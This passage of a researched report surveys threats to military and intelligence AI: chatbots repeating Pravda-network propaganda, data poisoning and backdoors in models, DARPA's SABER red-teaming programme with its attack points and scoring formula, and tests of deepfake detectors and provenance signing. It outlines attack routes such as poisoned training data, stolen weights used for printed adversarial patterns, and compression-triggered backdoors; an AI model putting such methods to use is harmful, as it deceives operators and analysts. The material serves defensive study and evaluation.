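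This suggests that retrieving several documents on the same subject is an easy form of protection, at least for a system that picks one label from a list. It would probably help less with a summary, which is supposed to include details that appear in only one document. It also works only if clean documents on the subject exist.

### Errors without an enemy

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 genuine reports, with no attacker involved. The models performed poorly on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were too confident in them. Showing the models worked examples or training them further on the task helped only partly. Newer models have since replaced those three, so the size of the problem may have changed. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*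 (2025) also found failures when sources conflicted about a hacker group. Filtering the material the models retrieved and constraining their reasoning consistently reduced failure rates.

Citations do not fully solve this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a Washington University in St. Louis study of the AI summaries above Google's search results. The study found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations.

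An analyst can catch a model's unsupported claim by opening the document it cites, but this check helps much less when the document was planted, because the claim is there. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake reports as genuine ones. The review found no study of whether models adapted to this field can resist such fakes. It also concludes that a model's score on a structured test doesn't reliably predict its performance in real intelligence work.

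### The Pravda network

The most closely studied case of possible planting outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts that republish pro-Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The researchers who named the practice "LLM grooming" argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network floods the web so that chatbots will repeat its claims, though they wrote only of a "potential intent". NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that someone close to the propaganda effort had the idea, but not that the network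 exists for this purpose.

The Pravda network's articles can reach a chatbot through its training data or a web search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network in Wikipedia's sources, in the user-written notes that correct posts on X, and in chatbots' answers. An analyst who checks a chatbot's claim on Wikipedia could therefore be looking at the same source twice. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, warns more generally that people and models may reason from the same corrupted material.

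In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 of the Pravda network's false claims, had repeated them 33% of the time. Seven of the chatbots cited specific Pravda articles, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. Six stated as fact that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine.

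The peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reported much lower figures a month later. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeated them from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They attribute Pravda citations mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

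The 8% average combines very different rates for different chatbots. Almost all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda came from Microsoft's Copilot, and all 34 were responses to ten narrowly worded prompts. Copilot answered those prompts 80 times in total, so it must have cited Pravda in roughly 40% of those answers. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim, but a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

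According to the study, ordinary users are unlikely to run into this material because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, or "data void". Intelligence analysts ask such questions every day. It makes little difference to them whether Russia meant to groom the models or merely published on a subject that few others covered, since the model retrieves the same page either way. The study also acknowledges that someone may create a data void deliberately.

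Later audits tested a wider range of false claims, so their results cannot show whether Pravda's influence has grown. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined chatbots' use of Russian state media. According to the website Ridl, 18% of the answers contained traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or links to related sources. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that in January, 11 chatbots repeated ten false news claims more than 28% of the time.

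The most recent results are more encouraging. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average the chatbots corrected the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. An analyst who used a search engine instead of AI might therefore do worse. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many answers marked as failures contained useful context. In the same month, however, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that chatbots including Google's Gemini had cited pro-Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions.

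NPR's questions and those in the April 2025 study were in English, which may matter for analysts who work with foreign sources. Ridl describes the effect of language in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study as marginal. But *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) found that six models' answers to questions about Russian narratives differed by language.

All these audits tested public chatbots, not the systems on classified networks. The results still matter to the Pentagon because GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, all of which NPR tested, though the versions and search settings may differ.

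### Forecasts and the argument over spending

*The NextGen Information Environment* (Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili, 2026) describes the deliberate poisoning of Western open-source models as a new front in information warfare. The February report forecasts that the trend "will probably increase" and that adversaries will write material for machines to read rather than to persuade people. Its publisher, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, is a research centre in Riga that does not speak for the alliance.

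The report's evidence comes from four expert meetings held in 2025 in Cambridge, Riga and Oxford. The participants talked without prepared papers, and the report attributes no comment to anyone by name. It includes no tests of models and does not mention the Pravda network. The forecast is plausible, given how easily anyone can publish a web page, but it is expert opinion. The statement that a trend already exists is also expert opinion, though the report presents it as fact.

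NATO researchers and companies also discussed generative AI at a specialists' meeting in Wachtberg, Germany, in March 2025. In *Rethinking Trust* (2025), Messier 42, a company that presented there, lists prompt injection, poisoned sensor data and inputs designed to deceive intelligence systems among the risks. The note proposes controls such as separating workloads and recording provenance, but gives no test results.

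In the Breaking Defense opinion piece *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, Mark Ginsberg argues that the Pentagon is spending money on the wrong problem. It funds tools that spot fabricated images, video and audio, through DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme and a contract with the company Hive, for example, but those tools cannot detect a language model that has learned to favour an enemy's version of events. As evidence that this can happen, he cites a DFRLab audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The audit found Pravda articles in the archive, and a major open model reproduced such material almost word for word when prompted.

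This is better evidence of contaminated training data than the chatbot audits, which mostly tested models that could search the web. But a model that can recite propaganda on request will not necessarily repeat it in a summary. Ginsberg also cites the study in which researchers used 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and claims that only complete retraining can fix a poisoned model. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened one of that study's backdoors.

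Ginsberg compares no budgets, includes no response from the Pentagon, and says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered this problem in its own systems. The U.S. government has also funded research on attacks against models themselves, through DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes and IARPA's TrojAI. These programmes are evidence against the claim that the government treats deception only as a problem of detecting fakes. They don't fully address Ginsberg's concern, because TrojAI looked for hidden triggers, and a model that has learned a slanted account of a war can repeat it without a trigger.

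His main remedy is to require provenance records for the training data of any model used in defence or intelligence. Such records would not have stopped the quarry rumour, which entered through the staff's own database long after training had ended. To stop it, the software would have to attach the words "unconfirmed, anonymous source" to every passage of the file, and the model would have to repeat those words in every summary.

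## Field tests of complete military systems by red teams

In a field test, a red team attacks the whole system under conditions close to those of war. Laboratory tests give a recognition model clean pictures one at a time, but on a drone the model receives whatever a shaking camera records through rain and glare. Other sensors may contradict the model, and an operator may review the result before anyone acts on it. The Pentagon has long had red teams break into ordinary software to test it, but in March 2025 it had no equivalent procedure for AI.

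### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Suppose that a printed pattern on a launcher's roof fools a drone's recognition model in 80% of laboratory pictures. In the field, the drone passes at an angle where the pattern can work only half the time. Even when the pattern fools the camera's model, the drone's heat sensor misses the launcher only a quarter of the time. When both fail, the operator watching the video overlooks the launcher half the time. The chance that the launcher escapes notice on any one pass is then

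0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.05

An attack that works 80% of the time on a model could work 5% of the time on a complete system, though these numbers are hypothetical.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals for its field-testing programme, similarly argues that most earlier research gave attackers complete control of a model's inputs and full access to its weights. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as an upper bound that attacks may not reach in practice.

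A complete system has weaknesses that the model alone lacks. For example, developers often compress a model by rounding its weights from 32 bits to 8 so that it runs on a small onboard computer. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a Sandia National Laboratories study, cites experiments in which the compression triggered a backdoor, so testers who examined only the uncompressed model would see nothing wrong.

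A system's performance can also decline without an attack, for example when dirt collects on a lens or an update changes a sensor's software. A red team therefore has to measure the system's performance in the same conditions without an attack, or it may mistake the effects of these other problems for the effects of its attack.

### SABER's targets and red team

SABER is a two-year DARPA programme to build a model red team for military AI and test its methods in two long exercises. It focuses on systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to the programme page, *SABER*. The first exercise involves a driverless off-road vehicle with cameras, heat sensors, satellite navigation, radar and lidar. The second involves a small helicopter-type drone with cameras and probably a heat sensor.

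Neither system resembles Maven, and the programme excludes generative AI, so it will not test language models that summarise reports. The drone's reconnaissance missions are the part closest to battlefield intelligence.

DARPA hires companies to develop methods of attack and one contractor to combine them into a single toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, then uses the toolkit against systems that other research teams have built. The government team also designs the exercises and evaluates the results, which keeps the work with experts but means that the attackers help to assess their own performance.

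Slides of the same title by Bastian (2025), the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, show eight points where the red team could attack. The team could change a scene that the system's cameras will film for training data, tamper with a sensor, corrupt the link between sensor and database, break into the database and poison the data there, or alter the model directly. Once the system is in use, the team could degrade the data reaching the model, probe the model for information about its design and training, or place a printed pattern or backdoor trigger in the scene.

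The programme's main novelty is that it combines physical, electronic, cyber and AI methods. Bastian wrote that nobody had previously combined all four in this way. In a hypothetical attack, a hacker copies the model's weights from the drone's computer, so attackers who began with no knowledge of the model can mount a white-box attack. A second specialist uses the weights to design a pattern, a third prints it on anti-glare material, and a fourth interferes with the heat sensor so that the drone has to rely on its camera.

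Every attack must work through the AI. The red team may hack a vehicle's sensor feed so that its software steers the wrong way, but it may not take over the steering directly. DARPA is not paying for defences, although the red team will report its findings to the systems' developers.

The call for proposals does not promise the attackers passwords, model weights or hidden access in advance. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), issued to bidders later that month, adds that the exercises will vary how much the red team knows, from white-box access through "gray-box" and black-box to "hidden-box". DARPA does not define the last term, but it presumably means that the attackers cannot send the model test inputs and see its answers. Comparing the same attack at different levels of access could show how much protection secrecy gives a fielded system. RAND could test this only on tiny images.

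The red team also faces several sensors at once, which could test RAND's advice to combine them. To isolate the benefit of the extra sensors, the testers would have to repeat the same attack with some of them switched off. Comparing the two exercises would not be enough, because the vehicle has more sensors than the drone but also moves more slowly and follows more predictable paths.

### What counts as success

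In the first exercise, the red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed. In the second, it tries to make the drone fail its missions. DARPA combines the damage with the time and money each attack takes in a single score:

ARTE = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in a given operation. A higher score means a more effective red team.

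For example, suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 12 km/h, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* and *C* are both 0.8, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, the score is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over each exercise, in this case to 2.0. The red team could do that by slowing the vehicle to 4 km/h, or by leaving it at 12 km/h and halving the time and cost of the attack.

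Both improvements matter, since an enemy is more likely to use a cheap attack that works quickly. But the score alone does not show which one the red team achieved. It also measures progress from the team's first attempt, so a 40% rise could mean that a very weak attack became slightly stronger. A commander deciding whether to trust the vehicle would need *P* separately.

Average speed also does not distinguish between misleading a system and confusing it. A vehicle that slows down because its sensors give conflicting readings, which may be a sensible response, may have the same average speed as one that drives around an obstacle that isn't there. But the second vehicle could pass its false detection on to other vehicles. Depending on how DARPA defines a successful reconnaissance mission, the drone might succeed by returning with a picture of a decoy instead of the real target.

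The *Frequently Asked Questions* say that the results will also take into account decisions by a human "on-the-loop", someone who supervises the system and can step in. Speed and mission success do not directly measure whether that person believed something false.

### Contracts, exercises and a NATO symposium

DARPA had planned to begin in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from 1 February 2026. BAE Systems won a contract worth up to $3.9 million, according to the contracts database HigherGov (2026), which lists 51 bids for the work. BidPulsar (2026), a site that republishes federal notices, lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Its partner, Scientific Systems Company, specialises in autonomous systems.

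The call for proposals allows four months of preparation, nine months for each exercise and two months to finish. If DARPA counts from 1 February 2026, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week. The first uses only existing tools and provides the baseline, and the others follow two, five and eight months later. On that schedule, three of the ground experiments would fall in 2026.

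DARPA does not appear to have published any results by late 2026. It may never publish the most useful ones, because everyone who attends the exercises needs at least a SECRET clearance and DARPA must approve any paper before publication. No public results yet address the 2025 statement on its programme page that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". RAND's desert trials do not address it because they did not attack a working military system.

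In mid-October 2026, four driverless vehicles from RACER, another DARPA programme, searched a range at Fort Knox in Kentucky for simulated enemies. RACER may be the source of SABER's ground vehicle, since one bidder's question assumed so and DARPA did not correct it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the vehicles found targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any shot. Testers considered them ready for deployment in other roles, such as carrying food and ammunition. The article mentions no attempt to deceive the vehicles, so the test doesn't show whether they can tell a real target from a decoy.

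NATO scientists discussed the same problems in October 2025 at IST-210, a symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems that the alliance's Science and Technology Organization held in McLean, Virginia. The NATO S&T Journal then invited expanded versions of selected papers for a special issue due in autumn 2026. Its editors come from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, TNO, Canada's defence research agency and elsewhere. The journal suggests adding new experiments and robustness tests, but its call for papers does not describe any findings from the symposium. Unlike many NATO research reports, the special issue is meant to be free to read, although authors must first have their papers cleared for public release.

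### Air Force testing since 2023

Two years before SABER, a U.S. National Academies committee examined how the Air Force tested AI. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the committee's report, found that research on attacks usually assumed unimpeded access to the model. The committee thought such attacks were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary security. It also found that standard test image sets were a poor substitute for operational conditions, that defences against known attacks did not stop new ones, and that making a model more robust often made it less accurate.

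The committee noted important exceptions. An enemy can use camouflage without access to the model, and an attack designed on one model may transfer to another. The committee also warned that testers cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor. IARPA's TrojAI programme later found many backdoors without doing so, but only in models tested in isolation.

Progress on the people and places needed for testing is harder to see. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to assess whether autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have met testing standards in realistic conditions, including enemy action. In March 2025, however, the Pentagon still lacked adequate tools for AI red teams, procedures for attacking complete systems, a suitable test range and guidelines for certifying the teams, according to Bastian.

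SABER is supposed to help fill these gaps by passing its methods to the testing director's office, the Army's office for simulation and training, and U.S. Cyber Command. But the Pentagon's AI strategy pressures the same offices to move faster. A red team that needs nine months to examine one vehicle could not keep up with the strategy's 30-day target for new commercial models.

### Is it easier to break into the network?

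An enemy may be able to deceive a military system without attacking its model with specially designed pictures. The National Academies committee concluded that the most likely danger was an intruder who reaches the AI through an ordinary weakness in the surrounding software. Smith and Ingram argue that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that the vulnerabilities military AI creates are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences may be greater once commanders depend on the AI.

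There is good evidence that attackers target the software around AI models. Smith and Ingram describe a malicious package uploaded in late 2022 under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. Some computers installed it in place of the real one, and it stole user names and files. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Opening such a model could run the attacker's code. These cases show that intruders can get in through the supply chain, but Smith and Ingram do not report that anyone used such an intrusion to change what a model recognised.

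Smith and Ingram state that their claim also depends on the attacker already having access to the system. Getting that access may be the hardest part. If an intruder has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking in and always succeeds afterwards, the overall chance of success is 5%, the same as for the printed pattern in the earlier example. None of the three studies measured how often intruders succeed against military networks. Their conclusions rest on expert judgement and published examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

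An intruder who alters a model before the armed force distributes it could affect every drone that uses it, while a pattern on a roof protects only one launcher. But an enemy in its own territory can change what a drone sees at any time, without access to a network. Intrusion may therefore be the greater danger to software in a data centre, while physical deception may be the greater danger to sensors over enemy territory. The two methods also work well together, since stolen model weights make it easier to design a printed pattern.

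SABER could show whether hacking a sensor or printing a pattern takes fewer resources to make the vehicle's AI fail. The rules exclude attacks that disable the vehicle without targeting its AI, so SABER won't show whether an enemy would do better with those.

### What field tests cannot show

A successful attack in a realistic exercise proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less. If a red team tries the same attack 30 times and never succeeds, the attack's true success rate could still be almost 10%, because an attack that works 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 30 take place in one sunny week, they provide little evidence about how the attack would work in fog or snow.

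The red team may also be more or less capable than a real enemy. SABER's attackers have limited budgets and work on site for about a week at a time, while a foreign intelligence service could spend years inside a supplier's network. The programme excludes techniques classified above SECRET, so it may leave out some of the most advanced methods known to the United States. But SABER could overestimate an enemy, because its government team may receive system information that a real opponent would struggle to obtain.

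Repeating a test more times does not reveal an attack that nobody has thought of. Bastian hopes that methods tested on the vehicle and the drone will apply to new systems, because the two differ in sensors, movement and viewpoint. The toolkit would then be useful more widely, but it would still contain only the attacks its developers had invented or copied. Opponents can also change their methods after the exercise, and a system that passes may be given a new model the following month.

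As a partial answer, the National Academies committee suggested that developers can add a monitor that tracks the AI's performance during operations and responds if it falls outside set limits. Testers then deliberately make the AI fail, for example with a simulated backdoor, and check whether the monitor detects the failure. They do not need to guess the enemy's exact method. This approach works best when a failure is visible, as when a vehicle leaves the road. A backdoor that hides one type of launcher might barely change the number of vehicles a drone reports, and the monitor would have no list of the real launchers to check the report against.

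## Tests of methods for detecting fabricated imagery and tracing data to its source

An enemy can mislead intelligence staff by getting a fabricated picture into their database, without deceiving a drone or attacking its software. Staff can look for traces of fabrication in the picture or check a protected record of its origin. Researchers have tested methods of finding such traces many times, and the scores usually fall when new image generators appear. Checking the record works however realistic the fake is, but the record cannot show that the object in front of the camera was real.

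### Two ways to check one satellite image

Suppose a staff receives a satellite image showing two launchers in the quarry from the earlier example. The quarry is actually empty, and someone cut the launchers out of an older picture and pasted them in.

An analyst who inspects the content compares the parts of the image with one another. The pasted pixels may have different noise or compression marks from the gravel around them. The shadows may also be wrong. On flat ground, an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length

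*L* = *h* / tan(*a*)

where *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon. If a launcher is 4 m tall and the sun was at 45 degrees when the satellite passed, the shadow should be 4 m long. If the older picture dates from a morning with the sun at 30 degrees, the pasted shadow is 6.9 m long. At 50 cm per pixel, that is 14 pixels instead of 8. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) gives inconsistent shadows and duplicated buildings as examples of flaws that detection software can highlight. But a careful forger can correct the shadow, and an AI generator can redraw the whole picture so that the noise matches everywhere.

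Checking provenance starts much earlier, when the satellite company first receives the image. Its software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel and on the recorded time and place, and signs it with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, Hash(image, time, place))

The staff's software recalculates the hash and uses the company's public key to check it against the signature. If a forger adds a launcher to the image, the hash changes and the check fails. The forger cannot make a new valid signature without the company's secret key. A successful check shows that nobody has altered the file since the company signed it.

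### DARPA's media-forensics programmes

DARPA started its Media Forensics (MediFor) programme in 2016. According to Biometric Update's *DARPA continues work on technology to combat deepfakes*, MediFor authenticated media at the pixel level. Its successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), started in 2020 and also looked for errors of meaning, such as a news photograph that does not match its caption. DARPA's *What is Semantic Forensics?* explains that forgers could often defeat purely statistical methods with little extra effort.

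According to DARPA's *Semantic Forensics*, a forger has to get every detail right, while a defender needs to find only one or a few mistakes. SemaFor relied on this advantage. In 2021 its manager, Matt Turek, told DARPA that it was very difficult for generators to get all the semantics correct. The programme also developed software to work out who had made a fake and whether they meant harm.

According to DARPA (2024), the two programmes had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods" by SemaFor's final phase. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), which looks back on both programmes, gives no detection scores to show how well these tools work. Some of the released tools are old. DARPA's *Analytic Catalog* includes an image detector trained on pictures from ProGAN, a generator introduced in 2017, and a text detector whose list of supported generators ends with GPT-3.5.

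SemaFor ended in September 2024. The following March, DARPA handed its open competition, AI FORCE, to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organisation UL Research Institutes. DARPA's *Challenge 1* describes tasks, published every four weeks, in which outside teams detect AI-generated media and identify their source. Some SemaFor contractors still work for the Pentagon. Military Times reports that a Syracuse University laboratory, which joined SemaFor in 2020 on an $830,958 subcontract, now has more than 20 tools for making and detecting fakes. The laboratory would not say which part of the Pentagon it works for.

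### Current scores for audio and video

The institute that took over AI FORCE also sponsored the clearest public test of audio detectors, which Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues describe in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025). Twelve teams submitted software to tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones, using recordings the teams had never heard from 21 genuine sources and 13 speech generators. The organisers adjusted the first task so that two SemaFor detectors scored 0.83 in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine recordings passed). That score therefore reflects the difficulty the organisers chose rather than the quality of SemaFor's detectors.

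The best team, from the Politecnico di Milano, got these results:

| Fake recordings | Fakes caught | Genuine recordings wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 5% | 0.87 |
| Compressed or otherwise processed | 67% | 7% | 0.80 |
| Disguised to avoid detection | 39% | 8% | 0.66 |

The disguises were simple. One was to play the fake through a loudspeaker and re-record it, which is slow but requires no knowledge of the detector. Fakes from the newest generators were among the hardest to detect. The Milan software also did badly on genuine speech from an Arabic collection. Judging by its published score, it flagged about 55% of those recordings as fake. An intelligence service that listens to foreign radio traffic could have the same problem. The organisers processed only the fakes, so the test does not show how many genuine recordings would trigger an alarm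 after passing through a poor radio link.

Even these scores depended on feedback from the organisers about how well the detectors were doing. The Milan team's first submission had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely better than guessing, and the team improved it over many attempts. A military staff that receives one suspicious recording will not have such feedback.

Video detectors have fallen further behind. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 genuine clips of people speaking in public and made 2,420 fakes with seven recent generators. They tested nine detectors, all trained on a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. The detectors' AUC scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier set of fakes and from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new set.

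The two detectors that analyse movement between frames did worst against commercial generators, with scores of 0.35 and 0.48. A score below 0.5 means that a detector usually rated genuine clips as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. The researchers left out commercial fakes of official statements because of the platform's rules, so the test did not measure how well the detectors identify them.

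People recognised 52.6% of the new fakes and 76% of the genuine clips. Shykula and colleagues call the first figure near chance, but judging by both figures, viewers still had some ability to tell the clips apart. If everyone had to answer "real" or "fake", they called 24% of the genuine clips fake. A viewer's verdict of "fake" then multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by about 2.2. The corresponding factor for a report from the launcher sensor is 18.

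Earlier tests also found falling scores. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Freely available detectors lost about half their AUC, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. The paper also notes that earlier scores on a large image collection were misleading because detectors could identify the fakes by differences in compression and resolution. NIST trained two image detectors on older fakes and found that one performed poorly on images from newer generators, while the other still performed well.

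### Fabricated satellite images

Satellite images differ from faces in that few people know what a particular quarry should look like. In 2019 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the Pentagon with maps and analysis of satellite images, implied that AI-altered images could be a severe threat to national security. Two years later, a team led by Bo Zhao showed how to make them, according to the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021).

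Zhao's team trained a generator on pairs of maps and satellite images of one city, then gave it a map of another. The resulting images showed the real streets of Tacoma, Washington, but looked like Seattle or Beijing. The Beijing version had taller buildings and darker shadows. An untrained viewer might blame these differences on poor image quality, so the researchers looked at technical features such as the distribution of colours and how often brightness changes across the image.

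The University of Washington's fake images are now too easy to serve as a test. At the U.S. Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (*GDD*, 2026) trained five modern detectors on them. The detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.98–1.00 on other images from the same collection, but only 0.45–0.64 on the laboratory's newer collection of satellite and aerial images.

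The Oak Ridge team also trained the detectors on part of its new collection and tested them on the rest. The first test used the same generators and sources of genuine images as the training data. The second used three new generators, and the third added genuine images from three new sources.

| Detector | Everything familiar | New generators | New generators and new genuine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
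| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The last two tests used the same 1,000 fakes, so any fall between them came entirely from detectors wrongly flagging genuine images. Co-SPY flagged 272 of 333 genuine images from one source, although they came from the same four satellites as many of its training pictures. The hardest images from that source included cloudy scenes, low-contrast pictures and landscapes without buildings or trees. An armed force monitoring a desert would have many such images.

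Increasing the contrast reduced false alarms for two detectors but slightly increased them for DINOv3-sup, the best performer in the hardest test. DINOv3-sup is also the simplest detector, with a single trainable layer added to a general vision model trained on ordinary web pictures. It worked better on new sources than a version trained on satellite images.

The detector DINOv3-sup caught 97% of the fakes from one general-purpose generator but only 30% of those from RSPaint, which alters a real satellite image according to an example. An enemy would probably alter real images, because checking against a map would expose an invented town but not two launchers added to a genuine picture of a quarry.

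To study such local changes, the laboratory first made a small collection by hand. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) altered 30 images and left 30 unaltered. They put objects such as cars and aeroplanes in plausible places and kept them at their true size in metres, since an object of the wrong size would reveal the forgery. Many fakes in older collections had blurred textures, warped shapes or website logos.

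The larger collection includes more than 2,400 locally altered images. The team used them to test TruFor, a program that marks altered pixels. After training on an older collection, TruFor had an F1 score of 0.95 on that collection and 0.27 on the new one. Training on the new collection raised the 0.27 to 0.80, but the test contained only kinds of alteration found in the training data.

NGA has also worked on the problem with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs U.S. spy satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA working with NRO to target satellite imagery ‘deep fakes’*. NGA's chief information officer, Mark Andress, said that an entire engineering team certified images and the data attached to them. NGA does not appear to have published any scores from this work. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes a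 NATO experiment on how deepfakes affect people.

Making a convincing fake image no longer takes a research team. In July 2026 Google paused a feature that added AI to satellite images after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). The pause does little to limit the use of generators that anyone can already download, including several that Oak Ridge used.

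### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that an image detector has the same error rates as the hypothetical checker for poisoned training pictures: it catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. If 1% of incoming images are fake, the chance that a flagged image is fake is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

These figures are illustrative. In a batch of 10,000 images, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and also flag 495 genuine images. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each flagged image, checking them all would take about 98 hours. The detector would still be useful for clearing images, since only five of the 9,410 it passed would be fake.

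In Oak Ridge's hardest test, the DINOv3-sup detector caught 72% of the fake images and wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if 1% of images were fake, about one in ten flagged images would be fake. Error rates in actual use could be higher.

A second detector with the same illustrative error rates could recheck the 590 flagged images. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, an image flagged by both would have a 78% chance of being fake. But the Oak Ridge team found low-contrast images that triggered false alarms in several detectors, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

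The share of fakes also depends on where the images come from. If half the satellite pictures posted by unknown accounts during a crisis are fake, 95% of the illustrative detector's alarms on them will be correct. A staff could trust the detector's alarms more on social media images than on those from a long-standing supplier. An enemy who knew this would try to get a fake into the supplier's deliveries, where analysts would be more likely to dismiss an alarm.

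### Content credentials and the 2025 guidance

Zhao now expects detection methods based on visual flaws, statistics or frequencies to become less reliable as fakes improve. ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* (2026) quotes him as saying that analysts will have to combine these methods with records of where the data came from.

In May 2025 the U.S. National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI issued guidance on such records with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) covers the data used to build and run AI systems. Its intended readers include defence contractors and owners of U.S. national security systems.

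The guidance recommends a signed database that lets users add entries but not secretly change old ones. Whoever changes a file should sign the new version. If an analyst crops the quarry picture, for example, the database keeps the original, the cropped version and the analyst's signature, so a later reader can see what the crop removed. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developers should stop the run and look for changes.

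The guidance also recommends content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to the media file itself. They can record where a picture came from, which tools someone used to make it and how it was later edited. The guidance warns that credentials alone cannot show whether content is true.

Hashes can also block the poisoning attack in which someone buys lapsed web domains and replaces the pictures on them. According to the guidance, buying enough domains to poison a large dataset can cost as little as $60. If the dataset's compilers publish a hash of every picture, developers can discard any that have changed. The check does not detect pictures that were already false when the compilers added them.

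Some AI companies put an invisible watermark in the pictures their generators make. Chopra (2026) reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that journalists found one in a wartime fake. A watermark can confirm that a picture is synthetic, but its absence proves little, because an enemy can choose a generator that does not add one.

### What provenance records leave out

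If the enemy parks two wooden dummy launchers in a quarry, the satellite company signs its picture of them and the picture passes every check. A spoofed drone likewise signs the wrong coordinates, so the signature certifies an error. Someone who breaks into the camera before the software signs the picture, or who steals the secret key, can make a false picture look properly certified.

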